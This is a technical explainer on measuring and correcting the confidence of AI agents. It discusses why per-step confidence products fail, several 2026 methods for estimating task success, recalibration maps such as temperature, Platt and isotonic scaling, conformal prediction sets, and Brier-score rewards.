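Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that multiplying the calibrated confidence values of a task's steps can give the wrong value for the whole task. In their example, an agent's task succeeds only if both of its steps do, and a single fair coin toss decides both outcomes. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so 0.5 is a calibrated value for each. The product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the calibrated values and their product are the same, but the task never succeeds.

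For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both succeed is

$$\Pr(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2,$$

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of those outcomes. A step with success rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.4 when $p$ is 0.8. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.72, while the product is 0.64. Depending on the correlation, the true chance can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. With three or more steps, even the correlation between every pair of steps isn't enough to determine the answer.

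Multiplication does work if each factor is the right conditional probability:

$$\Pr(\text{all steps succeed}) = \prod_t \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded}).$$

In the example, the second step succeeds 90% of the time when the first has succeeded, so both succeed 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). An ordinary step value is the wrong factor to use because it averages over runs that are on track and runs that have already gone wrong. The right factor is the step's success rate when every earlier step has succeeded, which is hard to estimate late in a task because few runs get that far without an error. If each step fails 5% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, only about 77 of 1,000 runs are still free of errors after 50 steps.

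The two kinds of step value also drift apart as errors accumulate. Let p be a step's overall success rate, q its success rate in runs with no earlier error, R the share of such runs, and ρ the correlation between an error-free start and success at this step. Lin and colleagues show that

$$q - p = \rho \sqrt{p(1-p)} \sqrt{\frac{1-R}{R}}.$$

With p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, q is 0.957 when 90% of runs are still free of errors and 0.983 when only 30% are. Small differences compound, so the product of twenty factors is 0.36 if each is 0.95 and 0.71 if each is 0.983.

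An agent builds on its own earlier results, so one error often makes the next more likely. When errors are positively correlated in this way, multiplying the true success rates of the steps underestimates the chance that the whole task succeeds. If the product of an agent's confidence values is much too high, the step values themselves are therefore probably too high. Lin and colleagues tested this by having a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, where a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for chains when their confidence values were multiplied. In the one condition with a measurable correlation between errors, overconfidence in the single answers contributed 0.468 to the error of the product, and the correlation changed it by only 0.048.

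### What counts as a correct step

Suppose the assistant has to move $200 into savings and then pay $300 in rent from a checking account that holds $400. It moves the money into a savings account that blocks withdrawals for 30 days. A reviewer who judges each step by its own goal marks the transfer as correct, even though it made the rent payment impossible. A reviewer could instead mark a step as correct only if the task can still succeed afterwards. The transfer then counts as the error, and the task succeeds exactly when every step is correct.

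The second definition also rules out the coin example in which the task never succeeds. Step 1 can't be correct if it guarantees that step 2 will fail, so 0.5 is no longer a calibrated value for it. But nobody watching the run can directly observe whether success is still possible, and estimating that is the same problem as estimating the chance that the task will succeed. The definition is consistent, but the builder still has to estimate that chance.

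Judging each step by its own goal also causes a problem if the agent can repair its errors, because multiplying the steps' success probabilities treats any failed step as a failure of the whole task. Suppose a task has three steps that each work 80% of the time, and the agent notices every failure and can retry once with the same chance of success. Each step then works 96% of the time and the task succeeds 88% of the time, but multiplying the original probabilities gives only 51%.

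Lin and colleagues measured both dependence and repair in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a plate and putting it away. They ran two small open models for up to 50 steps per attempt, with several attempts at most games. A planning program computed how far the agent was from its goal after each step. Comparing attempts at the same game kept differences in difficulty from creating a correlation. The correlation between an error-free start and success at the next step depended heavily on the definition of a correct step:

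| A step is correct if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| it doesn't take the agent further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| the simulation allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| it brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

Almost every step meets the first definition (96% of Llama's do), which leaves little variation to measure, and Llama's 0.021 could be due to chance. But small correlations still added up over many steps. For Qwen under this definition, the product of the step success rates after 20 steps was 0.490, while the actual share of error-free runs was 0.622. After 50 steps, the product was 0.139, about half the actual share of 0.274.

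After its first error in these runs, the agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of cases with Qwen and 63% with Llama, but it completed the task in only 10% and 8%, respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent used up in undoing the damage. Difficult games probably contributed too, since they cause both errors and failures. The agents' stated confidence in the action was still high at the step with the first error, averaging about 0.85.

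These difficulties are good reasons to estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed directly and compare that estimate with the actual outcome. Researchers proposed four ways of doing this in 2026.

### The last, average or lowest step value

The simplest way is to keep the agent's stated confidence in each step but combine the values without multiplying them. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared using the last value, the average and the lowest value. If an agent states 0.9, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9 over four steps, the last value is 0.9, the average is 0.79 and the lowest is 0.4, while the product is 0.31. Using the lowest value assumes that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step.

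They took the values from an agent that also uses them while it works:

1. **State.** With each action, the agent gives a confidence value and explains any doubts.
2. **Remember.** Both stay in the agent's memory, so it can take earlier doubts into account in later steps.
3. **Reconsider.** If the value is below a threshold, the agent generates three alternatives that address the doubts it described.
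4. **Choose.** It adds up the confidence values of identical alternatives, divides by three and takes the action with the highest score. If two samples propose action A with 0.9 and 0.7 and one proposes B with 0.95, A wins with 0.53 against 0.32.
5. **Look further back.** If the best score is still below the threshold, the agent reloads its full history and repeats the process.

They tested the method on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store, against several other agents. One of these was ReAct, a standard design that alternates between reasoning and acting. Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC of the value for the whole task:

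| Benchmark and agent | Last value | Average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct | 0.306, 0.913 | 0.286, 0.783 | 0.255, 0.667 |
| ALFWorld, full method | 0.174, 0.968 | 0.162, 0.905 | 0.093, 0.791 |
| WebShop, ReAct | 0.335, 0.863 | 0.342, 0.758 | 0.329, 0.608 |
| WebShop, full method | 0.188, 0.888 | 0.215, 0.782 | 0.210, 0.755 |

The last value was the best at separating successful runs from failed ones in all four rows, and the lowest value had the best ECE in three. The last value is less useful than it looks because it is only available when the run is over, and by then the agent has usually seen whether its plan worked. The lowest value so far is available throughout the run, but it can never rise, so it stays low even if the agent resolves its doubt at the next step.

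The last value also wasn't a good probability, despite its AUROC of 0.968. The full method completed 74.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, so giving every run a value of 0.743 would produce a Brier score of 0.191. The last value had a worse score of 0.218. It ranked the runs almost correctly but on the wrong scale, which is the kind of error recalibration can fix. The lowest value scored 0.176, slightly better than the constant.

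The full method raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop. A control that only sampled several answers reached 69.5% and 37.1%. But reconsidering an action can distort the confidence value. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues found that it often raised confidence more in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded, because the agent's further reasoning supported a bad plan. A version that kept earlier doubts in memory but did not reconsider actions had a lower ECE for the last confidence value on ALFWorld (0.109 against 0.174).

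The method needs no training, but it needs a model that can express uncertainty in words. This ability is weaker in models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters.

### Training the agent to forecast its success

A builder can also train the agent to state a better value. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a Qwen2.5 agent with 7 billion parameters writes an action at each step and then the chance, from 0 to 100, that the whole task will succeed. During training it attempts the same task six times. The outcome of each attempt, Y, is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it serves as the label for every step of that attempt. For a stated confidence c, the basic reward is

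$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

This reward is based on the Brier score, so the agent does best by stating the true chance of success. Training compares each attempt with its group's average and reinforces both success and accurate confidence. In the experiments, the reward also included small terms for using the right format and keeping the confidence values spread out.

In a first set of experiments, the agent trained on recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (a collection of text adventure games) and WebShop. Its AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.681 on ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 on TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 on WebShop. But a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored higher on the first two, at 0.787 and 0.855, and reached 0.799 on WebShop. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a step late in a run is more likely to belong to a failure. After removing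 what the formula could explain, the trained values still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so the agent had learned more than step number and output length. The WebShop figure is based on only about 20 successful examples.

The agent then trained on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, with four variants of the reward. The ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and training lowered the agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore came from learning that success was rare. The trained agents' Brier scores, 0.044 to 0.054, were about the same as the score from always giving the share of successful steps as the confidence.

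The first three steps give a fairer test, because the step number carries almost no information there. The AUROC in these steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. An agent trained the same way but without the reward for accurate confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.708 and did no better on its most confident steps. The reward didn't reduce the share of tasks the agents completed, which stayed at about 20%.

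*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* also separates two abilities that could produce this improvement: recognizing which tasks the agent is likely to fail, and noticing that the current attempt is going badly. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task isolates the second ability. On that comparison, the early AUROC hardly changed with training, from 0.606 to between 0.585 and 0.661. The agent mainly learned to recognize difficult tasks sooner. In one check, the untrained agent stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks when it always chose its most likely output. After training, even the first value helped to separate tasks the agent would complete from tasks it would fail, with an AUROC of 0.642 to 0.700.

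On TextWorld, training improved the early comparison between attempts at the same task. But the control without the confidence reward did about as well, so the reward may not be the cause. A live test on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. This kind of value could help the bank decide which requests to give to the assistant, but it would be much less reliable as a warning that a particular attempt has gone wrong.

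### Fitting a small model to whole runs

Token probabilities offer a source of evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent states. A run that stumbles early and recovers may have the same last step as one that went smoothly, so a builder who looks only at that step misses the difference. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, describe a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses the token probabilities from the whole trajectory (the full record of the run). It has three steps:

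1. **Collect.** Save the log-probability of every token that the agent wrote.
2. **Summarize.** Compute 48 features, in four groups: how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its level in the first and last steps, and the number and length of the steps.
3. **Fit.** Train a logistic regression, the usual classifier for probes, on the features of runs with known outcomes.

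The full version keeps all 48 features. The reduced version penalizes nonzero weights, so that only the most useful features remain.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu tested the method on eight benchmarks, mostly collections of questions that an agent answers by writing and running code. A language model judged whether the answers were right and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so some of the labels are probably wrong. Here are the results for short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam), again with the ECE first and then the AUROC:

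| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token probabilities of the last step | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| Reduced version of the method | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

The gain in AUROC on GPQA, from 0.610 to 0.706, is the best evidence that the rest of the run contains information that the last step lacks. The large improvement in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence, because temperature scaling pulls values toward 0.5 but can't move them past it, so it fails on questions that the agent nearly always gets wrong. A logistic regression can learn to give low values there. The regression's AUROC on these questions was only slightly higher than that of the last step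 with temperature scaling.

Fitting so few weights doesn't take much data. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained the method on 100 to 400 runs on SimpleQA, it had a lower average error than larger neural networks that processed the raw probabilities, and its results varied much less from one training sample to another.

The weights also show where in a run the warning signs appear. On GPQA, the most useful features came mainly from the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA they were spread over several groups. This is one reason a model fitted to one kind of task may not work on another. A model fitted to SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, than a model fitted to HotpotQA (ECE of 0.070 versus 0.082). But on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a model fitted to GPQA.

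The clearest failure came when a model fitted to multiple-choice questions was applied to Humanity's Last Exam. Its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504, so its confidence values were off by about half the scale on average, presumably because the agent succeeds much less often on the exam. It still ranked the runs as well as a model fitted to the exam itself, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644. A builder who moves such a model to a new task will probably have to correct its values again.

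Zhang, Xiong and Wu also fitted one model to seven of the benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, which contains practical tasks for a general assistant. This model had a better ECE than a model fitted to GAIA (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.25 an agent would get by giving every run a value of 0.5, so it is premature to present the model as a general reliability layer for agents, as they do.

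### Splitting success into claims

Many builders have neither token probabilities nor labelled runs. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, designed a method for them that needs only the text of one finished run. They borrowed the idea from safety engineering, where engineers argue that a system is safe by dividing that claim into smaller ones and attaching evidence to each. Language models carry out the first three steps:

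1. **Split the claim.** Start with "the agent accomplished the task" and split it into claims that are each necessary and together sufficient. Restate general claims in terms of the particular task.
2. **Attach evidence.** For each of the smallest claims, cite the steps of the run that support it or undermine it, or that show the agent never checked it.
3. **Score the claims.** In a separate call for each claim, state the probability that it is true, given the evidence and a shortened record of the run.
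4. **Combine the values.** Multiply them.

In one example, a coding agent has to repair a function that skips the last number when it computes an average. One claim is that the repaired loop processes every number exactly once. At step 14, the agent ran the function and got the right result, which supports the claim. In steps 20 to 25, it gave up on running the project's tests because a component failed to install, so part of the claim remains unverified.

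They applied the method to 2,094 runs by agents based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work with many tools) and SkillsBench (long tasks that require special skills). With Qwen-3.8 27B as the model that estimates confidence, the ECE and AUROC were:

| Method | SWE-Bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
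|---|---|---|---|
| One stated value for the whole run | 0.18, 0.66 | 0.49, 0.60 | 0.41, 0.65 |
| Share of ten true-or-false judgments | 0.24, 0.54 | 0.45, 0.62 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Token probabilities from a second model | 0.10, 0.47 | 0.22, 0.61 | 0.16, 0.46 |
| Product of the claim values | 0.09, 0.57 | 0.13, 0.62 | 0.11, 0.65 |

The third method uses Qwen to compute the probability of the agent's final action, since the agent's own model may not reveal its probabilities. On SWE-Bench Verified, its ECE was almost as low as that of the product of the claim values (0.10 against 0.09), but its AUROC of 0.47 was no better than guessing. Nearly all its values were close to 0.69, and the agents succeeded in 73% of the runs, so the calibration error was small even though the values didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. King and colleagues conclude that calibration error alone can be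 misleading.

That warning also applies to the paper's own method. Its Brier scores on the three benchmarks were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24, while giving every run the average success rate would score about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. The comparison slightly favours the average, because calculating it requires labelled runs and the method needs none. The method's main achievement is getting the general level of confidence right without labels. It was no better than a single stated confidence value at distinguishing good runs from bad ones, and on SWE-Bench Verified it was worse.

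The same pattern appeared with other agents. On runs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the method lowered the ECE from 0.19 to 0.05 and left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.61 against 0.63). On runs by Anthropic's Claude Code, the ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.64 to 0.54.

Multiplication works for these claims, although it failed for steps. The claims are parts of a definition of success, so an error that the agent repaired shouldn't count against them. Multiplying their values still assumes that the claims are independent, which King and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. They also compared rules for combining the values, using the same claims from a separate set of EnterpriseOps-Gym runs. The product had an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.28 for the lowest value and 0.51 for the average. The lowest value had a higher AUROC than the product, at 0.72 against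 0.67.

Part of the explanation may be that two errors offset each other. Language models state values that are too high, and multiplying many of them brings the result down. Ten claims at 0.95 give 0.60, and splitting the same claims more finely would give less. The results with GPT-5.6 Sol as the estimating model fit this explanation. Other language models judged that its claims followed the rules for splitting better than Qwen's did, yet its ECE was worse on all three benchmarks. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, its average value was 0.15, but the agents succeeded in 39% of runs. A builder who changes the estimating model should therefore check the values again, even though the method requires no labels to run.

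### When the value arrives and what a person can check

The four methods suit different situations, and their ECEs don't show which is best, because the researchers tested them on different agents and tasks with very different success rates. It is easier to choose by what each method requires and provides:

| Method | When the value is available | Known outcomes needed | Access needed | What a person can check |
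|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last, average or lowest stated value | During the run, except for the last value | None, apart from tuning the threshold | Text only | The agent's explanation of its doubts at each step |
| Training the agent to forecast success | From the first step | About 2,900 attempts in the live ALFWorld training | The model's weights | Only the value |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | After the run | 100 to 400 runs in the SimpleQA test | Token probabilities | The weight and value of each feature |
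| Confidence Reasoning Graphs | After the run | None | Text only | Each claim, its value and the steps cited as evidence |

A confidence value calculated after the run can help a person decide whether to accept a piece of code, because the code has no effect until somebody uses it, but it comes too late to prevent a bank transfer made during the run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu suggest that their features could also work on an unfinished run, though their main experiments use complete ones. Calculating the value afterwards adds a modest cost. A Confidence Reasoning Graph made with Qwen cost $0.04 to $0.07, while the agent's run itself cost $0.15 on average for office tasks and about $1 on the other two benchmarks.

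Known outcomes are also easier to collect in ALFWorld than in a business. ALFWorld automatically checks whether the agent completed a chore, so running 2,900 attempts is practical. To collect as many outcomes, a bank would have to let its assistant make thousands of attempts in a copy of its systems, and somebody would have to define success for each request. A few hundred labelled runs are a more realistic goal for most builders.

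The methods differ even more in what they let a person check. A feature weight can show that the agent was unsure in its last step, but not what it was unsure about. The agent's own explanation names a doubt but can't reveal a mistake that the agent didn't notice. A reviewer can compare a list of claims with the record. In one of King and colleagues' cases, an agent had to enroll an employee in health insurance. The claims that it had created the case, set its status, linked a survey and notified the employee had confidence values of 0.93 to 0.96. Together they gave 0.71, and claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the result to 0.58. The agent had succeeded, and a reviewer could see that the modest value came from many small doubts rather than any particular problem.

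In another case, the confidence value was 0.08 for a run that had also succeeded. The reviewer could trace it to a single claim, that the agent had followed company policy, which had a value of 0.10. The evidence was a step in which the agent tried to give a support case a status that the system didn't allow. The agent later corrected the status, but the model that collected the evidence left the correction out. A reviewer who looked only at the claims and their evidence would have agreed with the low value. The reviewer had to open the record at the cited step and read on to find the mistake.

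## Correcting a value that is too high or too low

Many raw confidence values rank outputs fairly well but on the wrong scale. If 70% of the recommendations that the bank's agent makes with a value of 0.9 prove right, the builder doesn't have to retrain the agent. It is enough to replace 0.9 with 0.7 from then on. This is recalibration, and it has three steps:

1. Keep a calibration set of cases with known outcomes that played no part in training the agent.
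2. Fit a map, which is a function that turns each raw value into the accuracy observed near that value.
3. Pass every new raw value through the map and report the result.

The calibration set must be separate from the training set because a model does better on its training cases than on new ones. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a map fitted to training cases gives values too close to 0 and 1. A builder with few labelled cases can split them into five parts, train a model on four and collect its raw values on the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out once gives every case a raw value from a model trained without it.

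### Temperature, Platt and isotonic maps

Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a single number T before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The builder picks the T that gives the lowest average penalty (−log p for the correct answer) on the calibration set. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Tripling the scores of 1.4 and 0 for the bank's applicant raised the probability of repayment from 0.80 to 0.985, and a T of 3 brings it back to 0.80. Changing T doesn't change the top answer, so accuracy stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this method the simplest and fastest of the corrections it compared, and often the most effective.

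Platt scaling fits two numbers, A and B, to a raw score f:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Af + B}}$$

A is normally negative, so that p rises with f. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, with two possible answers, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with B fixed at zero. B matters when an agent is confident and usually wrong. A confidence value of 0.985 corresponds to a score of 4.2. Dividing the score by a temperature of 3 gives 1.4, or a probability of 0.80, and no temperature can bring the probability below 0.5. Using B to subtract 2 from the 1.4 gives −0.6, or a probability of 0.35.

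Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. It requires only that the corrected value never fall as the raw value rises. Among all maps that meet this condition, it picks the one closest to the outcomes:

$$\min \sum_i (y_i - \hat f_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f_i \ge \hat f_j \ \text{whenever}\ f_i \ge f_j$$

Here y is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, f is the raw value and $\hat f$ is the corrected value. You can work a small case by hand by sorting the outputs by raw value and reading the outcomes from left to right. Whenever a number is lower than the one before it, you replace both with their average, and you keep merging to the left until the numbers never decrease from left to right.

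| Raw value | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected value | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1 at 0.60 comes before a 0, so the two become 0.5. The next outcome is also 0, which is below 0.5, so all three become 0.33. The two 1s at 0.75 and 0.80 merge with the 0 at 0.85 in the same way, and all three become 0.67.

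The example also shows the method's weakness, because the corrected value of 1 is based on three outputs and the value of 0 on one, too few to trust either value much. According to scikit-learn, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 cases. With fewer cases, Platt scaling is safer, particularly for a model that is underconfident by similar amounts at both ends of the scale. Random forests are often underconfident in this way, because a forest can give a probability of 0 only if every tree does. Platt scaling can do badly when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

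For problems with many possible answers, temperature scaling still needs only one number, while the other two methods need a separate map for each answer. But a builder who only wants the chance that the chosen output is right can label every case as right or wrong and fit a single map of any kind.

### A map can't find the wrong answers

If an agent states 0.9 for everything and is right 60% of the time, the correct map only changes every 0.9 to 0.6. More generally, if the raw values rank two outputs in the wrong order, a non-decreasing map can't reverse that order and can at most make them tie.

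Ties can make a map look better than it is. In the table above, the raw values have an AUROC of 19/24, or 0.79, and the corrected values have 21/24, or 0.88, because the merging turned four of the five wrongly ordered pairs into ties. But these are the same ten outputs that produced the map. On new outputs, the merged groups would also tie pairs that the raw values had in the right order. Platt scaling with a negative A leaves the ranking exactly as it was. (With three or more answers, temperature scaling can reorder outputs slightly, since its effect also depends on the scores of the losing answers.)

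Platt scaling can reverse a ranking if the fitted A is positive. This would happen with the token probabilities on Mind2Web, which tended to be higher for wrong actions than for right ones. Isotonic regression would merge most of those values into one. A reversed map would rank the actions better, but a builder should find out why the ranking was backwards before relying on the reversed map.

### Calibrate-Then-Act

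*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, February 2026) used a corrected confidence value to help an agent decide whether to look something up. The agent, Qwen3-8B, answered questions about obscure facts from the PopQA dataset. On 1,000 test questions, it was right 22.6% of the time from memory and 57.8% when it first retrieved a document. Its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.618. An isotonic map fitted to a validation set reduced this to 0.029.

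A correct answer from memory earned one point. A correct answer after retrieval earned only γ points, where γ was a random number between 0.1 and 0.65 that the agent could see. Retrieval is therefore worthwhile when

$$\gamma \cdot \Pr(\text{right after retrieval}) \ge \Pr(\text{right from memory}).$$

If γ is 0.4 and retrieval leads to a right answer 58% of the time, retrieving is worth 0.23 points on average. The agent should therefore retrieve if its corrected confidence is 0.15 and answer from memory if it is 0.5. This rule would have been nearly useless with the raw values. If the agent was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 0.84, while retrieval was never worth more than about 0.38.

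Ding and colleagues didn't program this rule. They put the corrected value into the agent's instructions and let it reason about what to do:

| Strategy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent without the corrected value or reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Agent without the corrected value | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
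| Agent with the corrected value | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The drop in ECE is much more impressive than the gain in points. But a constant value of 0.226 would have had an even lower ECE, and Ding and colleagues give no AUROC. The points offer an indirect check on whether the corrected values distinguish between questions. An agent that used the constant in the rule would retrieve whenever γ was above 0.39 and score about 0.26 points per question. The agent with the corrected values scored 0.293, so those values probably did carry some information about individual questions. But the agent without them scored 0.283, and a difference of 0.01 on 1,000 questions could be due to chance.

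A simpler task gives better evidence that an agent can use a probability it is given. The agent had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could either guess or pay to check a box first. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when its instructions included the probability that each box held the prize, and in 23% when they didn't. With its reasoning switched off, the figures were 20% and 11%.

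In a third task, a coding agent had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could test its guess first or run the code straight away, and it lost points for either. A small separate model supplied a probability for each format. An agent trained with these probabilities averaged 0.268 points per task, compared with 0.259 for one trained without them, and only the agent with probabilities learned to skip the tests when running code carried a small penalty. Ding and colleagues then deliberately made the probabilities worse. Giving every format the same probability, which provides no information, lowered the score to 0.251, while giving 95% to wrong formats lowered it further, to 0.203.

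### Prediction sets

A builder can also fix the error rate in advance and let the number of answers vary. Conformal prediction does this by returning a prediction set, such as "influenza or pneumonia", that contains the correct answer at a chosen rate. It also needs a calibration set. For each case in that set, the builder computes a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the correct answer fits the model's output. The usual score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

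With n calibration cases and a target error rate of α, the cutoff is the score at rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. For 99 cases and a target of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.75. The prediction set for a new patient then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25. A patient with 0.55 for influenza, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.15 for a cold gets the first two. A patient with 0.9 for influenza gets only influenza. If five diseases have a probability of 0.2 each, the set is empty.

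The guarantee is that

$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof ranks the new case's score together with the 99 old ones. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a poor model produces larger sets.

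The 90% is an average over cases, though, and the rate for a particular kind of case can be very different. If half the patients are children, the sets could contain the right answer for every adult and only 80% of the children. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A different 99 patients would give a somewhat different cutoff, and the long-run rate for any one cutoff will typically be between 84% and 95%. A larger calibration set narrows that range, but it doesn't close the gap between adults and children.

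An agent that works in several steps breaks the exchangeability condition. Lin and colleagues note that the usual assumption of independent cases generally fails for such agents. Suppose the bank's calibration set is 99 steps from ten successful account closures. In a new run, the assistant closes the wrong account at step 3. Steps 4 to 10 then happen in a situation unlike any in the calibration set, and their scores may all be far above the cutoff. The proof doesn't apply here because the order of the steps matters.

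Treating each whole task as one case avoids this problem. Ninety-nine separate requests from the same stream of customers can be exchangeable even if the steps within each request aren't. The guarantee then covers one prediction per task, such as a set of possible outcomes, but not individual steps.

### Prediction sets from fuzzy rules

Conformal prediction suits fuzzy classifiers because it works with any score, including one that isn't a probability. In a 2025 experiment, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez applied it to the association degrees of fuzzy rules. They trained classifiers with at most 15 rules on eight small public datasets, once with type-1 fuzzy sets and once with interval type-2 fuzzy sets. With type-2 sets, each nonconformity score is a range, so they sorted the ranges by a weighted average of the two ends and used a second weighting to break ties. The conformal guarantee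 holds for any sorting rule fixed in advance, but the choice of rule can affect the size of the prediction sets.

Accuracy, before any prediction sets, was as follows:

| Dataset | Cases | Classes | Type-1 | Interval type-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 3 | 96.7% | 92.2% |
| Wine | 178 | 3 | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| Glass | 214 | 6 | 44.4% | 45.8% |
| Heart | 270 | 2 | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| Haberman | 306 | 2 | 76.7% | 74.9% |
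| Ionosphere | 351 | 2 | 81.2% | 83.0% |
| Balance | 625 | 3 | 54.3% | 52.6% |
| Pima | 768 | 2 | 72.6% | 64.3% |

Type-1 classifiers were more accurate on five of the eight datasets and averaged 71.1%, against 69.5% for type-2. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez suspect that type-2 classifiers need longer training because they have more settings to tune. The type-2 classifiers also produced marginally larger prediction sets, but fewer empty ones. The paper shows the set sizes only in graphs. Adding a training penalty for rules that fire on the wrong classes made the type-2 prediction sets smaller and more consistent in size, without producing more empty ones. The penalty made no significant difference to type-1.

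They also tried returning a set of rules instead of a set of classes. In their example, two loosely written rules for "horse" fire on almost every animal, so "horse" appears in every prediction set. The set of rules shows which two are responsible, so someone can rewrite them.

The experiment doesn't report how often the sets contained the right class, which is the most important result. The share of non-empty sets is only an upper limit on this rate. An empty set can't contain the right class, so if 15% of the sets are empty, a 90% target can't be met. The guarantee doesn't establish the rate either, because the simple ranking argument above assumes that all the scores come from one classifier. To save data, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez pooled the scores of several classifiers, each trained on a different part of the cases. Their conclusion that type-2 sets quantify uncertainty better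 therefore rests mainly on the share of non-empty sets.

### Rewarding a language model for calibrated values

A map can be a poor fix for a language model that states 0.95 for nearly every answer, because there is little ranking to preserve. Training can change the values themselves. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for correct answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the reward. If the model states confidence c, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

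$$r = z - (c - z)^2.$$

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over users who differ in how sure they want the model to be before it answers.

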